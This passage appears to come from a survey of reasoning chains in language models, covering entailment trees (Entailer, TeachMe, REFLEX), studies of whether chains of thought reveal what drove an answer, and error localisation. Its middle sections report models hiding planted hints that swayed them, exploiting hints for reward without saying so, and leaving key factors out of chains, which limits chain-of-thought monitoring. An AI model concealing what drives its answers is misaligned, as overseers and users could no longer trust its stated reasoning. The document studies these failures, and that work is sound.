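Because there is no expert tree to compare against, three language models vote on whether each step's conclusion follows from its premises. The vote agreed with human judgments on more than 88% of a sample of steps. A second score, coverage, measures how many of the article's key concepts appear in the valid part of the tree. The table shows four of the ten models, with all figures in percent. The last column leaves out steps that broke the labelling rules and gives the range across the three kinds of reasoning.

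| Model | Valid steps | Coverage | Valid steps among those correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4 | 54.1 | 56–73 |
| Grok 3 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 74–87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.2 | 69.7 | 42–59 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 24.3 | 57–63 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of valid steps, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest coverage. Li and colleagues conclude that such models "still lack a genuine grasp of reasoning itself". The last column makes that hard to accept, because most of Grok 3's failures were steps that broke the labelling rules, and the judges accepted about three-quarters or more of its steps that followed them. An explanation for an ordinary reader would not need those labels. The models tested were all released by mid-2025, and three of them also served as judges.

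Longer trees were not more useful. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 both averaged 4.9 valid steps per article, but Grok 4 wrote an average of 20.1 steps in total and o3 wrote 11.7. Someone checking Grok 4's trees would have to read about four steps for every valid one.

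## Whether a chain shows how the model reached its answer

EntailmentWriter started from the correct answer, so even a flawless tree would show only that the answer follows from the facts. Whether a chain also explains how the system reached its answer depends on the connection between the chain and the answer.

EntailmentWriter writes its chains after the answer is chosen, so their content doesn't affect the answer. Some systems write a chain for every candidate answer, score the chains, and return the candidate whose chain scores highest. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer but doesn't have to.

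Post-hoc chains are weak evidence of where an answer came from, because a program trained to write chains will write one for almost any statement. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) had an early version of their system write chains for the three wrong answers to each of EntailmentBank's 1,313 training questions, and it produced all 3,939. They give an example of a chain for a false hypothesis: a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The step is valid, and its only fault is a false premise, which a reader might not notice on a less familiar subject.

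Paid workers then marked the false premises and invalid steps in these chains. Tafjord and colleagues used the labels to train the finished system, Entailer, to check its own chains.

### How Entailer chooses an answer

Entailer uses the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, as the largest EntailmentWriter did. The same network performs three tasks. It writes premises that might entail a given hypothesis. It scores from 0 to 1 whether a single statement is true, which Tafjord and colleagues call the direct score. It also scores whether a conclusion follows from given premises, regardless of whether the premises are true. For example, for the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, the network proposes the premises that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. It scores the first premise at 0.995 and the inference from the two premises to the hypothesis at 0.998.

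To answer a multiple-choice question, Entailer goes through these steps:

1. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis.
2. It writes several sets of premises for each hypothesis (six in the best configuration).
3. It scores every premise and every step, and discards any set in which a score is below 0.5.
4. It keeps the set with the highest product of scores.
5. It treats each premise in that set as a new hypothesis and looks for premises that support it, up to three levels deep.
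6. It returns the answer whose chain has the highest score.

The score of a chain with premises *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

chain score = *s*(*p*₁) × *s*(*p*₂) × … × *s*(step)

and the score of each premise is

*s*(*p*) = max(direct score of *p*, chain score of *p*)

Tafjord and colleagues report that Entailer was uncertain whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but had high confidence that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hypothesis has a direct score of 0.60, the two premises score 0.95 and 0.98, and the step from the premises to the hypothesis scores 0.97. The chain score is then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90, so the network gives the hypothesis a much higher score through the chain than it does directly.

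Entailer next tries to support the premises. For "A suit of armor is made of metal", it might propose that armor is made of steel (0.99) and that steel is a metal (0.995), with a step score of 0.998. The product is about 0.98, higher than the premise's direct score of 0.95, so Entailer keeps the extra level and the whole chain's score rises to about 0.93. If the product had been below 0.95, Entailer would have discarded the new premises and left the original one as a leaf.

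Entailer's chains end in statements that the network scores as very likely to be true, rather than in facts from a source. In the experiments, Entailer had no source text.

The algorithm printed in *Entailer* uses the larger score except at the root, where the hypothesis always takes its chain score, even when its direct score is higher. This exception matters for lookup questions. The network is already very confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System, and a chain that compares the masses of planets adds nothing. If the direct score were 0.99 and the chain score 0.90, Entailer would still use 0.90 to compare the hypothesis with the other options. Without the exception, Entailer could choose an answer by its direct score and display a chain that had no part in the choice.

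### What the guarantee costs

Tafjord and colleagues compared Entailer with direct answering, in which the same network picks the option with the highest direct score. They used 500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA (OBQA) and 557 questions from QuaRTz about how one quantity affects another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Entailer's best configuration.

| Method | OBQA | QuaRTz |
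|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Entailer | 75.2 | 75.4 |

Choosing answers by their chains made no significant difference to accuracy on either dataset. However, the test is old and used a network that was not especially accurate. Much larger models, given worked examples in their prompts, had already reached 91% on OBQA in 2022. A model that strong might lose accuracy if it had to choose by chain score.

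The researchers also tried a combined method that returns either Entailer's answer or the direct answer, whichever has the higher confidence. On 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions, this method did not choose the answer with the highest-scoring chain. Any chain displayed beside such an answer would be post-hoc, and a reader could not tell these cases from the rest. Since the combined method did not significantly improve accuracy, there was little reason to give up the guarantee that the answer is the one with the highest-scoring chain.

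Entailer's larger drawback was its speed. It took about 360 seconds to answer a question with four options because it generates and scores many candidate steps. Limiting chains to one level reduced this to about 80 seconds without significantly affecting accuracy, but a reader who doubted a premise would then have no further support to inspect.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains faithful in the TeachMe paper's sense, which mainly means that the answer follows from the chain. A post-hoc chain with valid steps would meet that requirement even if the model had guessed the answer. Tafjord and colleagues also argue that the chains are faithful because Entailer by definition selects the answer with the highest-scoring chain. This reason comes closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of faithfulness, which concerns how the model reached its answer.

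This correctly describes how the answer was selected, since a different answer would have won if the network had scored a premise low enough. The chains also do more than repeat the direct scores. On 51 of the 500 OBQA questions, Entailer chose a wrong answer where direct answering was right. Since the two methods were about equally accurate overall, Entailer presumably corrected a similar number of direct answering's mistakes.

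If the network gives "Copper is magnetic" a score of 0.95, the chain shows that score but not what in the network or its training produced it. The network also receives the conclusion along with the premises when it scores a step, so a high step score could reflect how likely it already rates the conclusion to be true, rather than whether the premises support it. Training on invalid steps should make this less likely, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out. Tafjord and colleagues also concede that the network sometimes scores contradictory statements as true, which makes it unclear what should count as its belief.

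A single chain also omits part of how the model selected its answer. Like EntailmentWriter, Entailer writes each chain to support a hypothesis it has been given. It then chooses an answer by comparing the chains. If the best chains for two options scored 0.42 and 0.40, a user shown only the winning chain would not know how close the decision was. Showing the losing chain and both scores would be a more faithful explanation, but it would give the user more to read.

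### Planting a hint

No outside program selects the answer from the reasoning in a chain of thought, so researchers have to test experimentally whether the chain reflects what determined the answer. In one design, they plant a clue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the chain mentions the clue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers in the worked examples, or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

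*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering. By Young's account, the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When models learned through further training to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

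Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The measure is

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose chain acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

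Young classified 10,276 influenced answers, of which 69.7% came with an acknowledgement. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses explained almost none of this variation.

The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main classifier, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method counted any chain containing certain phrases, such as a mention of the professor, as an acknowledgement and had three other models vote on the rest. The table gives the acknowledgement rates in percent.

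| Content of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags in the prompt list this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4 | 88.4 |

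The difference is clearest with the professor hint. Almost every influenced chain mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's opinion. A chain might mention the opinion, then present a scientific argument that seems to reach the professor's answer independently. Whether such a chain is faithful depends on whether the argument or the opinion determined the answer, and readers cannot tell that from the text alone.

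Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a more lenient classifier, and the model may also have changed. The rise from 25% or 39% to 69.7% therefore does not establish progress.

Young ran each condition only once, so some answers counted as influenced by a hint may have changed for unrelated reasons, as a model's answers to hard questions can. It also matters that Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hint that points to the right answer is harder to detect in a chain, since the model can often write a sound argument for that answer.

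The answer text that a user sees may be less informative than the chain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking text and answer text of 12 open-weight models across 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking text, and in 11.8% it did not acknowledge the hint at all. A product that displays only the answer text would therefore hide most of the acknowledgements.

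There is also evidence that a model may be set to follow a hint before it writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, which are small classifiers that make predictions from the numbers inside a model. Probes applied before the chain of thought began could predict whether a model would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the entire chain. This suggests that some chains of thought are close to post-hoc, though it does not prove that the chain had no effect on those answers.

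Planted hints are artificial, but the inconsistent answers about the Ajay River show that similar problems can occur with ordinary questions. To test whether models use illogical steps without realizing it, Arcuschin and colleagues asked each model to review its own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an unacknowledged illogical shortcut. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the 56 other questions, so its success on the 13 may reflect a general tendency to flag steps.

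These studies did not test the most capable models available in late 2026. Many of the newest commercial models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so the public has to rely mostly on what developers report. Anthropic states that the verbalized reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, reflects its subsequent behavior well. This is encouraging for predicting what the model will do next, but a chain could predict an answer well and still omit the reason for it.

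### Altering the written reasoning

In the other main design, researchers change the chain and check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after half the chain is removed, it probably didn't need that half.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this idea to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains per question, cut each chain off after every sentence, and asked for an answer each time. In a second test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, from 0 to 1, averaged over all the points where they cut or altered the chain. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

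| Task | Change after cutting the chain | Change after a planted mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The three science tasks at the bottom are closest to the work on entailment trees. EntailmentBank takes its questions from ARC, and Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on OpenBookQA. On all three tasks, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. These questions suit a step-by-step explanation, but a large language model could usually answer them without one, so its chains were mostly post-hoc in effect.

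Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models also relied on the chain less when they were larger or the sums were easier. This is probably because more capable models can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

Two further tests looked at why a chain helps. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the benefit did not come merely from extra computation. Rewording the chain made little difference, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in its phrasing. However, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites work in which meaningless filler did improve performance on certain reasoning tasks. In such cases, a model may need to write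 something before its answer, but what it writes need not explain the answer.

Splitting a question into parts can make the answer depend more on the written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tests a method in which a model does this and answers each part separately. Mistakes planted in the reasoning changed the final answer more often with this method than with an ordinary chain of thought. Cutting the reasoning short still had its smallest effect on OpenBookQA.

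Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the test of planted mistakes on newer, though still small, models. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these tasks was 86.5%, 74.8%, and 57.9%, respectively, so it followed its written reasoning more closely on tasks where it was less accurate.

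The arithmetic questions had received different kinds of mistake from the other questions, which could explain part of this trend. Jia and Mu therefore planted wrong numbers in harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of those errors carried through. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of mistake. Their figures suggest that the kind of mistake matters too, because misleading statements in words carried through at most 24.2% of the time in the same problems.

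A model that recovers from a planted mistake may have noticed and corrected the error rather than ignored its reasoning. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from open correction, but the share counted as silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave to the language model that classified the cases. Only the share of errors that carried through stayed the same.

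Both kinds of alteration can show that a chain affected the answer, but neither reveals the model's actual process, because the chain may leave out something else that also affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent account of that process to compare the chains with.

### When the model cannot answer without the chain

One reply to this evidence is that most of the failures involve questions the model could answer without reasoning. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to reason in writing, where a reader can follow it. Bürger and colleagues, in the paper discussed below, attribute this argument to Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who held that the chains in earlier failures merely rationalized an answer the model had already computed. In experiments on tasks that required a chain, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found the written reasoning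 highly informative. Jia and Mu's results also support the reply, since errors in the chain had more effect on harder tasks.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model to rate whether chains from several leading models contained all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. The chains scored well on difficult benchmarks. This shows that the text contains a complete argument, but not that the argument was the only influence on the answer. For example, a model influenced by a professor's opinion could write out a complete scientific case for the professor's choice.

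Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the reply directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, the model chose among 10 thyroid conditions using a patient's laboratory values and other details. They kept only cases in which the model, when forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%. In those cases the chain could not have been rationalizing an answer the model already had.

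To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they compared how often the model was right when the prompt included the detail and when it did not, using at least 1,000 chains for each estimate. The minimum share of correct answers that the detail influenced is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

where *p*₁ is the probability of a correct answer with the detail and *p*₀ the probability without it. If the model were right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, *R* would be 0.10/0.50, or 20%. A chain that reported its influences properly would then mention the patient's sex as a reason in at least 20% of the correct answers.

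For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never gave either as a reason. A language model judged whether a chain gave the detail as a reason, and it did not count chains that only repeated the detail while listing the patient's data. Its labels matched the researchers' own in about 93% to 95% of the sample they checked. On a second medical task, the chains also underreported the effects of age and sex.

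Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned about the laboratory values and then adjusted its answer for the patient's sex at the last moment. They took chains written without a given detail, either the patient's sex or the thyroxine field, and added that detail to the prompt while keeping the chain fixed. They then read off the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have passed through the chain, by changing what the model wrote about other matters.

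The experiments cover models of up to 31 billion parameters, and larger models may report their influences better. The measure also can't detect false claims of influence, so a chain that listed every detail as a reason would get a perfect score. Because no readable explanation can list everything that slightly affects an answer, Bürger and colleagues count only details that raise the chance of the correct answer by more than 8 percentage points.

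Within these limits, the result shows that a model can depend on its chain of thought and still leave an important reason out of it. A doctor reading one of these chains might find a sound argument from the laboratory values and agree with the diagnosis, without learning that the model would have been less likely to reach it if the patient's sex had not been stated.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that chains report a factor reliably when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on that factor. If they are right, a chain of thought for a multi-hop question should be more trustworthy about an intermediate result that takes several written steps to work out, such as the number of committees in the Fine Gael question, than about a detail that only makes one answer more likely.

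## Finding and correcting errors with a reasoning chain

A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer, but a reader can still check it as an argument. If a chain leads to a wrong answer to a well-posed question, it contains at least one false premise or deductively invalid step.

A reader can find the error by working back from the wrong answer. Suppose the penny chain supported its false premise, "A magnet can attract copper", with two more statements, "Copper is a metal" and "A magnet can attract any metal". The reader first checks the two statements directly beneath the answer and sees that the one about magnets and copper is false. The reader then checks the statements beneath that one and finds the false claim about all metals. If every statement directly beneath a false conclusion were true, the error would be in the inference from those statements to the conclusion.

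The search finds one fault, and there may be others. Entailment is also looser than deduction, so it can be unclear whether the fault is a false premise or an invalid step. In a dialogue that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reproduce, their system TeachMe answered that gills allow sea birds to breathe, because aquatic animals use gills for breathing and a sea bird is a kind of aquatic animal. We could call the first premise false, since some aquatic animals have no gills, or call the step invalid because it ignores exceptions. Either way, the user knows where the error is, and in this dialogue the user corrected it by adding that birds do not have gills.

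A reader who has only a fragment of evidence can judge whether it is false, irrelevant or insufficient. That is enough when a system has quoted the wrong document or an inaccurate one, but it helps less when the fragment is sound. For example, Entailer, which chooses answers by scoring their chains, wrongly answered that plants in a desert grow closer together. A fragment might say that deserts contain little water, which is true and relevant but doesn't support the answer. The reader can ask for more evidence but has nothing specific to correct. Entailer's chain adds that plants are forced to grow closer together as water decreases, and the reader can reject that statement.

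### What was wrong with Entailer's chains

In *Entailer*, Tafjord and colleagues classified the 51 OBQA questions that their system got wrong and direct answering got right. They attributed 33% of the errors to false beliefs, such as the one about desert plants, and another 20% to faulty questions. Some of these questions had more than one valid answer, and others were ambiguous, for example about whether "animal" includes humans.

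The remaining 47% were reasoning errors. In one chain, Entailer concluded that cooking food requires a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can provide heat. Both premises are true, but an electric stove can provide heat too. A few other chains failed because of an exception. One concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a kind of fruit.

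In the largest group of reasoning errors, 20% of the total, a premise nearly repeated the answer. Strictly speaking, these chains have a false premise rather than an invalid step, because a statement entails itself. Counting them as false-premise errors would bring that category to about half of the 51 errors. But finding such a premise helps a user little, since rejecting it is much the same as telling the system that its answer is wrong.

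The 51 cases are less than half of Entailer's errors on these 500 questions. Direct answering also failed on the rest, so false beliefs may well have been more common among them.

### Correcting beliefs in TeachMe

TeachMe uses Entailer's network and adds a memory of users' corrections. The penny example took two corrections. TeachMe first answered that a magnet can attract a penny because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then gave the chain with the false belief about copper, which the user also had to reject. The user could not have found that belief in the first chain, which did not include it.

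TeachMe stored "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper". When the user then asked whether a magnet can attract a copper pan, it retrieved the second sentence and correctly answered no.

For each new question, TeachMe uses keyword search to retrieve up to five stored sentences and adds them to the network's input. For each possible answer, it also writes one chain for each retrieved sentence, which must start with that sentence, and one chain that can start with any sentence. It then chooses among the chains in the usual way. The network's parameters never change.

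A user can also accept the premises but reject the inference drawn from them. When asked what migrating animals use to find locations, TeachMe chose GPS satellites, because the animals need to find locations and satellites can be used for that. The user marked this as bad reasoning, which blocked the inference but left TeachMe without an answer. After the user added that migrating animals have an internal magnetic compass, TeachMe chose the correct answer, the planet's magnetic patterns.

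### Teaching by simulation

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first used a simulated user to test whether corrections help with new questions. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, a program stored the most important fact from a human-written explanation of the right answer. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Storing the facts for every training question, including those TeachMe had answered correctly, would have added only about one more percentage point.

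The simulated user never read a chain, so this experiment tests the memory and not whether a chain helps anyone find an error. The net gain on OBQA was 22 of 500 questions. Since 74 answers changed from wrong to right, about 52 must have changed from right to wrong.

Some of the improvements were lucky. In a sample of 50 of the 74 corrected answers, 24% relied on spurious chains. One of these supported the answer that dunes and castles can be made of the same thing with the premises that some birds live in forests, some rabbits live in forests, and some dunes can be made of the same thing as castles. In another 20%, the stored fact was only remotely related to the question.

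When Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong, the most common problem, at 54%, was that the memory held the right fact but the search didn't find it. For example, TeachMe had stored the fact that mammals are warm-blooded, but when asked whether a toad, a snake, a turtle or a skunk is warm-blooded, the search missed that fact and TeachMe chose the toad.

### Teaching by real users

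Eight people from the researchers' organization then taught TeachMe. The researchers chose 31 OBQA questions that it struggled with, all based on five key facts. The users worked on five of these questions, one for each fact, and the other 26 were the test. A session took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on the five questions rose to 97%, and accuracy on the other 26 rose from 38% to 55%.

Across the eight users, 41 test answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Before teaching, TeachMe correctly chose salmon when asked what uses gills to breathe in water. After teaching, it retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. The statement was irrelevant to the question, but it shifted the scores just enough for a bad chain about penguins to score highest.

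Only 12% of users' actions in TeachMe marked a fact as false, and 5% marked the reasoning as bad. About 61% supplied a fact that was missing or that the user wanted TeachMe to use instead. Someone who knew the right answer might have supplied many of these facts without the full chain, after seeing a fragment of it or only the wrong answer. In some cases TeachMe found no acceptable chain and just listed the facts it had considered, so users had no chain to inspect.

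The trial shows that people could improve the system by correcting it in ordinary sentences, on a small set of closely related questions. No group worked from fragments alone, so whether chains are better than fragments for teaching remains untested here.

### Automatic repair of inconsistent beliefs

A program can also find conflicts among a model's beliefs without a user. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that does this with Entailer's network. For each question, REFLEX writes chains for and against every possible answer and joins them into one network that averages more than 350 statements. It labels each statement true or false according to the model's belief and records the model's confidence in the label. It does the same for the rules that connect premises to conclusions. Further rules require that a statement and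 its negation have opposite labels and that exactly one answer is true, although REFLEX can break most of these by incurring a penalty.

When the labels conflict, a program called a constraint solver looks for the cheapest set of changes, where

cost = sum of the confidences of all reversed labels + sum of the confidences of all broken rules

In one example, the model labelled as true the statements that heating ice will melt it and that melting will leave a puddle. It also labelled as true the rule that these two statements entail that heating ice will leave a puddle, yet it labelled that conclusion false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its confidence is 0.9 in the first premise, 0.8 in the second, 0.9 in the rule and 0.3 in its rejection of the conclusion. Reversing the label on the conclusion overrides 0.3 of confidence, and every other repair overrides at least 0.8. REFLEX reversed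 that label, which gave the right answer.

Kassner and colleagues define consistency over the rules whose premises the model believes. It is the share of those rules whose conclusions the model also believes. The table gives consistency and accuracy in percent, before and after repair.

| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
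| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by about 8 to 11 percentage points, but accuracy barely changed. The solver gives more weight to the beliefs the model is most confident about, and these can be false. For example, the model was confident that river deltas are water reservoirs and that water reservoirs could always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled as false the conclusion that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water, but REFLEX changed that label to true. A person who knew some geography would have corrected one of the premises instead.

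### Finding the first wrong step

The chains in TeachMe and REFLEX are short and have marked premises. Many current models write longer, step-by-step solutions, and the corresponding task is to find the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level. The task covers only the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a step gives *x* = 2 when it should be 3, the following steps may be valid algebra applied to the wrong number. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error starts from a later step where the failure becomes visible.

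Experts find it difficult to locate errors in a reasoning chain. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and a reference solution to consult. Three of them checked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if needed to get three to agree. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts all chose the same step for 66.7% of the grade-school problems, but for only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH problems, the set where they agreed least.

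Zheng and colleagues scored models by an F1 that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, and its reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Both models are from 2024, so these scores are only a baseline. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared models trained specifically to judge steps. The best overall had extra training on many labelled steps, while one trained on automatically guessed labels did very poorly.

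Looking for faulty reasoning only behind wrong answers can miss many errors. In the *ProcessBench* annotations, 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. TeachMe's simulated user made no correction when the answer was right, so any faulty chain behind a right answer went uncorrected.

Some evidence suggests that structure helps models find their own errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models located errors more accurately in structured reasoning than in an ordinary chain of thought, and that the gap grew with model size. When smaller models missed the first error, they tended to choose a later step, so a correction that kept everything before that step would have kept the first error too.

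More structure did not reliably help people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for errors in solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had planted one error in some solutions and left the others correct. The table gives results for six formats, in percent.

| Format | Planted errors located | Correct solutions flagged as wrong |
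|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Sub-questions solved in order | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Answer without unfolded reasoning | 60.0 | 12.5 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2 | 17.4 |

The plain chain of thought did best on both measures. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so every figure rests on fewer than 50 judgments. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some correct and some not, and could have found errors by comparing them. Lim and colleagues planted errors in multi-hop questions from HotpotQA in only two of the formats, the sub-questions and the template, so the comparison is uneven. The solutions averaged about four steps, and people would probably do worse on longer ones.

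### Whether repairing the step repairs the answer

Replacing a wrong step may not be enough, because the model can make another mistake later. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on 767 failed attempts at a puzzle about converting resources by fixed rules. In each attempt, the model's first error was to confuse a new state with one already visited. When the model restarted just before the error without help, it succeeded 16.5% of the time. With that one step corrected, it succeeded 45.4% of the time.

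They then used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, marked 3,197 errors in failed solutions by two other models and wrote a minimal repair for each. For every error, the researchers also asked the original model the same short question four times, testing only that step. They classed an error as recurring if the model answered incorrectly at least twice. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right when the model restarted at recurring errors.

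| Model | Questions | Cases | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | GPQA-Diamond | 41 | 17.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPQA-Diamond | 22 | 4.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Humanity's Last Exam | 272 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 54 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

Over all 389 cases, a single repair raised the success rate only from 6.2% to 11.1%. The gains on GPQA-Diamond were large, although one of them was an increase from one right answer to six. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are compatible with no gain. According to Li and colleagues, the results differ because both models normally answer more than 89% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, so they can usually finish the solution after a repair, whereas they often go wrong again on Humanity's Last Exam.

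Some of the repairs may have been wrong. Another model checked a sample of 48 and confirmed 87.5% of the marked errors but only 78.6% of the repairs.

### Correcting the statement or the process

Correcting an answer may leave the cause of the error in place. TeachMe's answer depends on its chains, so rejecting a premise can change the answer, but the network that produced the false belief stays the same. The correction has no effect when the search doesn't find it, as might happen with a question about what will stick to a fridge door that mentions neither magnets nor copper. A model's answer depends even less on an ordinary chain of thought, so correcting a sentence in the chain may not change the answer.

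Li and colleagues' results on short questions strengthen this objection. Only 15.5% of the 3,197 errors were recurring. In the rest, the model answered the isolated question correctly at least three times out of four, so it usually had the knowledge but failed to apply it in the middle of a long solution. Storing the correct statement in a memory like TeachMe's would only add a statement the model can already produce. The developer would have to find out why the model made the error in that context, which the written step does not show.

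Editing the network's parameters would act on the process more directly. But Dalvi Mishra and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated such methods only in limited settings, such as correcting a single error, and that an edit could cause uncontrolled changes elsewhere.

The objection matters less to a user who only wants the right answer to one question. A developer can ask related questions to check how widely a correction applies, as the user did with the copper pan. The trial with eight users did this on a larger scale, with 26 test questions that depended on the same five facts as the questions the users had corrected. After teaching, TeachMe still got 45% of the test questions wrong.

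## Whether people judge answers better with fragments or with chains

A person who corrects a system usually knows or suspects that its answer is wrong. Most users face the more basic decision of whether to believe an answer. An explanation helps them decide well if it leads them to accept more of the right answers or reject more of the wrong ones.

### Why both kinds of answer matter

Suppose a system is right a share *q* of the time, and people accept a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. The share of answers they judge correctly is

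accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*)

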